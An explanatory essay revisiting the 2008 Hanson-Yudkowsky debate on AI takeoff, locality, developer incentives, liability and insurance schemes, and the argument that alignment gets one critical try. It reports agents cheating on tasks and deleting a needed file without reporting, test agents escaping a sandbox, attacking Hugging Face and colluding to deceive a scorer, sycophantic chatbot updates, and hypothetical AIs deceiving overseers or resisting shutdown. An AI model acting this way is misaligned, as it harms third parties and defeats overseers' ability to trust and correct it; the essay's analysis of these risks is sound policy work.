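# "Friendly Projects vs. Products": must advanced AI be right the first time, or can markets and trial correct it?

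## What Hanson's post said, and whether one AI project could leave the rest behind

The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts, most of them from November and December 2008, about how suddenly artificial intelligence might overtake people. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They shared a blog at the time, Overcoming Bias, and MIRI later collected the posts and the authors' comments in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

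"Foom" means a very fast, largely self-driven rise of one AI from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson summarized the case for it in a post called "AI Go Foom". The argument is that a program, unlike a human brain, can rewrite all of its own code. Its rewrites improve as it gets smarter, so its growth speeds up, and a single computer might go from below human level to world domination within days. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the classic version, in which a small team builds such a system with very little computing power.

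Yudkowsky also gave the idea a simple mathematical form. Let y be the level of technology and t the time, and suppose that human researchers, whose brains stay the same, produce ordinary exponential growth, y = eᵗ. If the researchers instead run on the computers they are improving, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached, so dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point, and it goes to infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky did not expect a literal infinity, and he granted that with poor enough returns this feedback loop runs slower than the original process. Hanson found the model unpersuasive because it includes only two things that speed each other up and omits other factors, such as diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors affect each other, and the combined result is usually ordinary exponential growth.

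Yudkowsky thought that if a foom happened, only the AI's own goals would protect people. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose final goals and behaviour are good for people, and he wanted researchers to learn how to build one before anyone built an unfriendly one.

### The post of 5 December 2008

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post "Friendly Projects vs. Products" opens with the board game Imperial. It looks like Diplomacy, a war game in which each player runs a nation in the First World War, but its players are bankers trying to make money from the war. The banker who has lent a nation the most controls it. When another nation threatens, the banker can fight it or buy control of it. Hanson liked this as a way to mute conflict in a modern economy, by letting hostile groups buy shares in each other.

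Hanson then separated two worries about any project to create "new creatures", meaning AIs or "ems" (his word for human brains emulated in software). Project friendliness concerns whether the race between projects will make winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Product friendliness concerns whether the creatures will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Hanson wrote that he could not tell which worry people mainly had in mind when they talked about friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that it was product friendliness, "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

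Hanson was fairly relaxed about the race. He thought most races leave a moderate inequality that the losers can live with. Projects that fear something worse can merge, share information or buy shares in one another, and leaks and common technical standards narrow the gap even when nobody intends it. Where this fails, he expected the cause to be the distrust that troubles all human cooperation.

The share purchases work like insurance. Suppose two projects race for a prize that only one can win, and each owns 30 per cent of the other. The loser still collects 30 per cent of the prize, so it has less reason to sabotage its rival and more reason to help. But this depends on the winner paying out. Shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims, and a project more powerful than the courts could ignore them. Yudkowsky had come close to this objection a week earlier, when he warned that one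 member of a technology-sharing compact might withdraw, build up private advantages while watching everyone else's open work, and still become able to take over the world.

Hanson's post is a few hundred words long. The contrast between a market of many developers and a single secretive project appears in the surrounding posts, but Hanson did not argue for the market in this one.

### The secretive firm and the sharing market

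Hanson had begun the debate on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", a post about an imaginary company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements private and go on improving its tools until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

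Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a head start on self-improving tools could ever let one project leave the rest behind, Engelbart's seemed promising. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky countered that Engelbart's tools helped further research too little for the improvement to sustain itself, so the failure shows little about a mind that can redesign its own thinking.

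One case can't settle that. In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed fifteen features of contests in general that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The lead grows when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins make future wins likelier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when information leaks and when firms need each other's inputs or own shares in each other. Hanson noted that the form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any rival, while farming and industry produced far less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

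Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on the list mattered. He added one he called recursivity, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and said he focused mostly on that. He disliked the word "friendliness", because a mind stronger than all others can still be Friendly in his sense if its values are good. People can judge from the size of a lead how soon and how much to worry about those values, but not what the values are.

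The day after "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson argued in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies start in a wide variety of styles and then converge on a standard, leaving behind those who stick with odd designs. He thought AI would need a huge stock of content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share improvements.

His sharpest words about the lone project came on 7 December in "Wrapping Up". Most people who thought such a plan could succeed, he wrote, would see a declared intention to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war, however benevolent its promised values. (He added that if Yudkowsky were sure, he should push ahead anyway.)

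Hanson's account of what Yudkowsky wanted partly matches the positions Yudkowsky set out four days later in "What I Think, If Not Why". Hanson got the general course of the event roughly right, though he put the growth at "a few weeks" and Yudkowsky said the argument would hold equally well for a foom lasting two years. Hanson also correctly described the engineering aim, which was to build an AI whose values stay fixed through a billion rewrites of its own code.

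Hanson was further off on where those values come from. In another post he had described a team of geniuses making a god that loves whatever they tell it to love. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers must not write in their own preferences. Instead, the AI would work out what humanity's considered values have in common and replace its own code with the result, a scheme he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He thought it was unfair and inaccurate to describe this as total war on everyone else.

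Hanson replied that even a very indirect choice of values is somebody's choice, and that many people would see the attempt as war anyway. He seems right that many would see it that way. The procedure's fairness affects what the AI would do to outsiders, but they would have to decide how to react before they could check it, and Yudkowsky had no method for convincing them. Yudkowsky also did not deny how much power was involved. Within the week he wrote that, given a fast takeoff and an AI with precisely specified goals, it takes some work to find a way *not* to take over the world.

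### Locality

None of this matters much unless one project can get that far ahead. Hanson said the real sticking point of the debate was locality, the degree to which a project can advance on its own and leave all others far behind.

Hanson divided an AI system into its architecture, meaning its few most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning the many small parts that fill it. He argued that if developers mostly follow common standards, AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and architecture makes little difference, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to picture one project pulling far ahead of the others. A "local foom", in which one project rapidly outgrows the rest, would require architecture to matter more than content and somebody to find powerful architectural insights in rapid succession. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights,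 each doubling a system's power and so making it just powerful enough to find the next, would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough".

"What Core Argument?" gives the reason for so high a bar. Hanson measured power by something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI that could overpower them all would have to be about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more powerful than one person, and it would start far below one person. He put the whole climb at over twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that he also doubted a gain of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement until it could build molecular machines, and further growth after that.

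Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. Hanson offered this as an example of too little, but it is the top of the range that Yudkowsky thought would get an AI to its decisive technology. So they disagreed about how much power is enough, as well as about how many insights remained to be found. Hanson's measure assumes that an AI must outweigh the world's economy, while Yudkowsky's assumes that one technology nobody else has would be enough. Neither had much evidence about the supply of insights. Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws of the human brain as a sign that evolution had left much to improve, and Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car.

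Yudkowsky's better argument was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they learn, so gains would stay with whoever made them and compound there. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Different architectures make the barrier far higher, which is why, he said, AI programmers in 2008 might import raw data but never ready-made understanding. Improvements to source code are even harder to trade, since an AI can edit its own mind much more easily than it can sell the edit to an AI of another design. AIs clever enough to get past these obstacles would already be able to do AI research themselves, and by then the takeoff would probably have started.

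The two men met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson (2011) recounts in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the motion was again about locality, or whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson read little into the result, because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

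### Leaks and acceleration in 2026

The AI of 2026 does not closely match what either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of human writing. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky had said that he was emphatically not using neural networks, and he expected a well-designed mind to need little data. Hanson did correctly expect that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human content.

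The evidence on trade now goes against Yudkowsky. He said nobody could buy understanding off the shelf, but anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which is very nearly the same thing. These models are also close behind the leading ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open flagships had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch.

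Other measurements give somewhat different lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index combining many tests. For cybersecurity skills alone, it estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Even ten months is a short lead compared with UberTool's.

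Some of this catching up comes through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's maker Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

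Whatever its share, distillation is a leak of the kind Hanson counted on, and it gets around the problem of the two apples. The models need not have the same architecture, because they share human language and code. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so a developer that keeps its best system for internal use gives them no outputs to learn from. All the lags above compare models that the public can use, so they do not measure the lead of an unreleased model. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

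The best evidence from inside a lab favours Yudkowsky's position. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

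The estimate is uncertain. METR's main index gave a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

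Still, this is recursivity in a real company, where AI's output is going back into making AI with a far better return than Engelbart ever got. It is also far from a foom. A year of progress at double speed puts a lab one year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If Anthropic alone had sped up, that year would exceed every public lag given above. If its rivals are accelerating in the same way, the result looks more like Hanson's AI sector growing quickly together. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so its finding doesn't show which is the case.

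According to METR's account of its own access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies ordinarily sell a product while guarding their methods, as UberTool was supposed to do, and this prevents some of the leaks Hanson relied on. The remaining leaks are also less useful to followers when the leader moves faster, because a three-month lag then means a larger gap in capability.

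### If no AI wins, but people still lose

Yudkowsky had a second argument, which holds even if Hanson is entirely right about locality. He wrote under "Wrapping Up" that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't zoom ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't zoom ahead of humans. Improvements that AIs can trade among themselves may be of no use to a biological brain. He compared people in such an economy to a country where nobody can invest and no new technology can be adopted. He thought that unless the AIs had some built-in care for people, they would gain a great deal by excluding the slow and defenceless humans from the system, and could easily agree to do so.

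Hanson replied that AIs would have to keep the peace with each other, and that they would do it through institutions such as property rights. Exterminating or robbing one class of owners would put those institutions at risk for everyone. "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" develops the point, arguing that economists understand well enough how wholly selfish creatures can cooperate, and that policing them would cost somewhat more than policing humans. In a world of vast wealth, even a tiny share of income would keep unproductive humans comfortably alive.

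This gives AIs a reason to respect human property only as long as they can't easily separate it from their own. Yudkowsky thought they could, because an AI that can watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code has far less need for the rough general rules people use to protect themselves from cheats. A group of such AIs might agree on an exception for humans without fearing that one of them would be the next exception. Hanson's view of property leaves some room for this, since he accepted that societies could cancel some claims and keep the rest of the system. He expected future societies to honour modest old claims but refuse to enforce those that gave most of their income to a few ancients.

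Hanson also asked Yudkowsky why he assumed that an AI would be "really genuinely selfish" merely because nobody had explicitly designed it to be friendly. The answer depends on what its makers build and how careful they have reason to be.

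## Whether developers have reason enough to make safe products

Hanson thought that AI developers have fairly strong incentives to avoid building something that rebels against them. He didn't list these incentives, but an AI that ignores its owner is of little use, and customers won't keep paying for it. He allowed that developers of a very destructive AI might receive a larger share of the gains from success than of the losses from disaster, and that this could justify regulation. But he expected most failures to come from poor judgement, with developers overestimating their control over their AI.

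### What customers notice

Companies now sell AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, and some of these agents cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that gets the task marked as done without doing it properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed, and finished without filing a report.

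OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was 4.1 per cent), but far too narrow to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

So a company can sell a capable agent that rarely cheats, at least on these tests, and competition has not yet forced the others to match it. We can infer much less from the spread in cheating rates about whether customers would punish a bad score. Until Gray Swan published its figures, most public safety data came from the developers themselves, and buyers had no easy way to compare cheating rates. The spread does not simply separate careful companies from careless ones either, since Google also makes Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0 per cent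 of runs. A better test of market discipline would be whether the worst models now lose customers and whether their successors improve.

Buyers would also have to decide which kind of safety they want. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

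Customers sometimes like a product that is less safe. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

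When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, enough users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. In its January 2026 notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI said some of them had preferred its conversational style and warmth, though by then only about 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day. They had not asked for the April update back, so their protest doesn't prove that they missed the flattery. Still, a developer that trains its AI on customers' approval will get an AI that is good at winning approval, and the April update shows how far this can differ from serving customers well.

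OpenAI fixed that fault quickly because a great many people could see it. Other faults may become harder to see as AI improves. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) distinguish between harm caused by an AI that isn't good enough at its task and harm caused by an AI whose goals conflict with its user's. They expect the first kind to become rarer as AI improves. The second could grow, because AI's abilities have tended to advance faster than developers' methods for aligning it, and a more capable system can do more damage.

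### Harm the developer does not pay for

Customers have less reason to complain when the damage falls on somebody else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

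Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Making a company legally liable for all the harm it causes doesn't remove the externality if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion expects to gain $10 billion by releasing a new model, and the release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $50 billion (1 per cent of $5 trillion). The firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $5 billion (1 per cent of $500 billion). It expects to come out $5 billion ahead, so it releases the model.

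The firm in this example knows the risk exactly and acts sensibly from its own point of view. It would also turn down a $4 billion safety measure that would halve the risk, because the measure would save the firm only $2.5 billion, though it would save society $25 billion. The release could still be worthwhile, but only if the benefits to customers exceeded $40 billion.

A disaster that killed everyone would kill developers and their families too, so developers who believed their product had a real chance of causing one would have a strong reason to stop, even if continuing were profitable. This is the best support for Hanson's view that incentives are a smaller problem than judgement, but it applies only to developers who believe in the danger.

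### The least cautious developer

After Yudkowsky replied that product friendliness was his main concern, Hanson added a paragraph to his post. He now thought the main problem was "the tails of the distribution of bias among project leaders", meaning the few leaders whose judgement is furthest off. He thought that if every project agreed the danger was very serious, they would take close to the right amount of care to isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values, and develop them slowly enough to track their progress.

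Even if the average project leader is cautious, a single reckless project may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of ten independent projects has a 5 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty projects, it rises to about 64 per cent.

These figures are chances of recklessness. Harm is less likely, because a reckless project must also be capable enough to build something dangerous, and then be unlucky. Developers' mistakes also aren't independent, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. If the ten always erred together, the chance that any of them was reckless would fall to 5 per cent, but then all ten would be reckless at once.

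Hanson's remedies for an unequal race, leaks and common standards, protect the losers by keeping them close behind the winner. But they also add to the risk, because more projects can then build a dangerous system and more leaders need sound judgement. If one project is far ahead instead, the outcome depends on its leaders' judgement, and nobody can correct them.

Yudkowsky wanted to design a way of making AI friendly and persuade others to use it. Hanson granted that this was one way to reduce the bias, but suggested that prediction markets might work better. There, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain model causes at least $1 billion in harm within a year of release. If it trades at 8 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 8 per cent. Anyone who knows better, including the developer's own staff, can profit by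 trading until the price reflects what they know. An overconfident leader would then face a public estimate of the risk that other people had backed with money.

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a contract on extinction would trade at almost nothing even if every trader thought extinction likely. Traders can price only disasters that they and the exchange would survive, and somebody has to work out from those prices how likely the worse ones are. Hanson offered markets as a way to form a believable consensus, but the leader he was most worried about is the least likely to believe it, and a price does nothing to stop a leader who thinks the traders are wrong.

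### Making developers pay for near misses

Liability puts pressure on developers to make safe products, whatever forecasts about AI they accept. The law usually makes a driver pay for a crash only if the driver was careless. For unfamiliar dangers, where courts struggle to judge how much care is enough, it often imposes strict liability instead, which makes the person responsible pay however careful they were. Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) gives dynamite and pet tigers as examples and proposes treating harms from a runaway AI the same way.

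Hanson would also require liability insurance, because strict liability has little effect on someone who can't pay. The owner of a dangerous dog, for example, would have to show that they could pay for an attack before the dog had bitten anyone. For AI, this requirement would rule out a business plan that works only because the company can go bankrupt if things go wrong.

The third part of the proposal is a formula for extra damages, which rise with the resemblance between an accident and a foom:

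D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

D is the amount the owner owes, and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. N is the number of eight conditions that contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others. The eighth is that its owner monitored it negligently.

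If M is $1 million and F is 2, a wide-ranging AI agent that deceives people and causes $9 million in harm meets three conditions, so its owner owes $10 million × 2³, or $80 million. If all eight conditions apply, the owner owes $2.56 billion for the same harm. Because each condition doubles the liability, a dispute over a single one could be worth more than the original harm. Some conditions would also be hard to establish. The Hugging Face attack clearly involved agents, but a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had monitored them negligently, which is the sort of question strict liability is supposed to avoid.

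Hanson expects this to work because he thinks a foom requires many things to go wrong at once. For every full disaster there should be many near misses, in which the AI tries to hide its plans and fails, say, or escapes but lacks the abilities to do great damage. Owners who want to avoid paying for near misses would take precautions that also make the full disaster less likely. Hanson uses "near miss" to mean an accident that hurts somebody, so there is a victim who can sue. Under the formula, the owner would pay nothing for an attempted takeover that people stop before it does any damage.

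Hanson offered the scheme as a compromise that would do a lot of good if the risk of foom is high and cost little if it is low. Yudkowsky said that if governments enforced it worldwide, he "could see it actually helping".

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a similar proposal based on tort law, which covers lawsuits over injuries. No one can sue over human extinction, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that lawsuits would fall short even in smaller catastrophes. If an AI killed a million people, compensating the victims would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil (2024) therefore argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that when victims sue over a smaller accident, courts should charge the developer for the catastrophe that could have happened.

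Weil imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into joining and conceals this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court finds that using this AI carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation for the harm they suffered.

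Hanson's formula counts warning signs, while Weil's method requires an estimate of the risk itself. Weil admits that making this estimate is very difficult, but argues that every policy on AI risk depends on one. He adds that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. US law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts can change these rules, and that legislatures could do it sooner.

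Weil's award also makes the developer bear the full expected cost only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Otherwise the developer might get away with paying nothing, and the award must be larger to make up for it. The firm in the earlier example had an expected loss of $5 billion while society's was $50 billion, a gap of $45 billion. Suppose near misses have a separate 10 per cent chance. To close the gap, each near miss must cost the firm $45 billion ÷ 0.10, or $450 billion, which it could just about pay. (Anything above $50 billion would be enough to stop this particular release, but a firm expecting a larger gain would need the full amount to make the right choice.)

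If the chance of a near miss is only 1 per cent, the sum needed is $4.5 trillion, nine times what the firm is worth. Taking everything the firm owns would add just $5 billion to its expected loss, bringing the total to $10 billion. That equals what the firm hopes to gain, so it would have no financial reason to prefer safety to release.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. He also accepts that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones. In the example with $450 billion damages, halving the chance of a near miss would save the firm $22.5 billion. The firm would gladly pay for a measure that did this, even if it left the chance of catastrophe unchanged and gave people fewer warnings.

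### Who would insure it

Compulsory insurance is one response to Hanson's problem of the least cautious leader. Weil argues that it adds a more cautious decision-maker, the insurer, who must put up its own money. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny still has to convince an insurer, or find investors willing to set aside enough capital to cover the risk. An insurer that doubts AI could cause human extinction can still charge a reckless developer more, as long as it takes smaller accidents seriously.

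But insurers vary in their judgement too, and a reckless developer needs only one of them to agree to cover it. Insurers can also go bankrupt. No private company could credibly promise to pay $4.5 trillion, so an insurer that sold such a policy would be in much the same position as the firm. It would collect premiums in good years and leave most of the losses from a bad year to others.

Trout (2024) proposes charging developers for the largest risks in advance. Developers would pay the government a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size, and the programme would fund research on modelling and reducing those risks. The government would collect the fee before any disaster, which avoids the objection that nobody would be left to collect it after extinction. The government still couldn't compensate people for extinction, so the benefit has to come from the incentive and the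 research.

Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is easier to measure than danger, but two developers with equally large training runs would pay the same even if one had taken far more care. Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI risk because it is very hard to tell how much a particular action by a developer adds to the risk, and easier to trace an accident back to the system that caused it.

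US states have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to report their technology's risks and their safeguards against them. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million and, unlike a bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm.

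Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315 is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A $1 million penalty would hardly deter the company in the example above, which stood to gain $10 billion. The reports and audits could matter more, because insurers need a record of near misses to price the risk, and juries need one to judge how close an accident came to something worse.

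## The argument that humanity gets only one try

Liability, insurance and audits can push developers to take more care, but that helps only if careful developers can find out whether an AI is safe. Hanson relied on isolation, testing and slow development to find this out. In the comments under his 2008 post, Yudkowsky told him these methods would not work, no matter how seriously every project took the danger.

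Yudkowsky thought an AI's goals had to stay fixed through a billion rewrites and also be exactly right, because missing or distorting a single human value could turn a utopia into a dystopia. He called building a Friendly AI a "win-or-fail math problem". Both requirements needed mathematics that nobody had, and he admitted that he did not know how to build one.

The billion rewrites help explain why he wanted mathematics. Suppose each rewrite has the same small, independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, and nothing repairs the damage. For the goals to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the chance of corruption per rewrite must be no more than about one in 100 billion. No practical amount of testing could establish a rate that low.

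This requirement has lost much of its force, because developers now improve AI mainly by training new models, and have trained dozens of them rather than a billion. Yudkowsky's objection to testing does not depend on the requirement. He put it in an aside, "context not i.i.d.", where "i.i.d." stands for "independent and identically distributed". Statisticians can safely generalise from a sample when its cases don't influence one another and come from the same source as the cases they want to predict. Yudkowsky meant that tests of an AI don't meet this condition.

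Hanson asked why people couldn't learn anything useful about the values of stronger AIs by watching AIs develop through near-human levels and slowing down where necessary. He also asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince other people that the problem was so hard, since they would then work on it too and hold off until they had a solution. The debate book contains no answer to either question.

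### Clean tests, different conditions

Suppose a developer puts an AI through 3,000 independent tests and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. (That is still not very low. An AI that handles a million tasks a day could fail a thousand times a day.)

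The calculation works only if the situations the AI meets in use resemble those in the tests. Suppose the AI always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up 2 per cent of its use and none of its tests. It will pass all 3,000 tests and then fail in use 20 times as often as the calculated limit. If the developer runs three million tests of the same kind, the limit falls to 0.0001 per cent, but the AI still fails in 2 per cent of its use.

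Statisticians call a difference like this a distribution shift. The usual remedy is to add the missing situation to the tests, but nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world.

### From "AGI Ruin" to "Irretrievability"

Yudkowsky expressed the idea more clearly in a 2016 text on Econlib, an economics website, than in his 2008 exchange with Hanson, where neither used the phrase "one shot". The 2016 text compares aligning a superhuman AI to sending a probe to Neptune. Engineers have to get the probe's design right the first time, and tests on Earth don't change this because conditions on the journey are not quite the same.

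In "AGI Ruin", a list of dangers published in June 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try". He meant the first time that an AI could take over if it tried, so that people's survival depends on its choices. He accepted that developers can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that a bad enough mistake with a dangerous system would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

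By then he no longer demanded exactly the right values, as he had in 2008. He said he would gladly accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought that people could solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. So showing that perfect alignment is unnecessary does not answer his later argument.

"AGI Ruin" also partly answers Hanson's question about near-human AIs. Some problems may appear only once an AI is capable enough. For example, it might behave well to deceive its developers, which a weak AI can't do effectively. Developers could try to produce such problems early and study them, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on stronger AIs.

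Yudkowsky published the fullest version of this argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Three of its examples show different ways a project can go wrong when nobody can repeat it.

Developers can correct many errors in an AI by shutting it down or retraining it, but not an error that leaves the AI able and willing to stop them from doing either. A mistake with NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander similarly removed the means of correcting it. The lander's designers had foreseen that it might need repairs, so they gave it a radio link for software updates. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, its battery was deteriorating, and engineers sent an update to manage it. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, so the engineers could not undo the mistake.

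The Mars Observer shows the danger of novelty. NASA lost contact with this $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers, and understood the relevant physics very well, but it had never flown this probe on this journey.

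France made a fatal mistake in its plans for the Maginot Line, the fortifications it began building in 1929. French planners had learned from the First World War and expected the forested Ardennes to delay an invasion long enough to move up troops. In May 1940, German forces came through faster than they expected. The French could then see the flaw in the plan, but they had lost the country and could not fight the campaign again.

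The argument that these examples support has five steps:

1. Some AI, or some group of AIs, will eventually be able to kill everyone.
2. If it does, people can't try again.
3. All the experiments that people can safely learn from must therefore use AIs that are unable to do this.
4. The change from those AIs to one that could succeed is large.
5. So a method that works in the experiments may fail when everyone's survival depends on it.

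The argument does not depend on a "foom", a sudden runaway jump in AI capability, because gradual change can still be too fast to correct. The German invasion of France in 1940 took weeks and crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences. The argument also does not assume that theory alone could make AI safe, a view that Yudkowsky says he never held.

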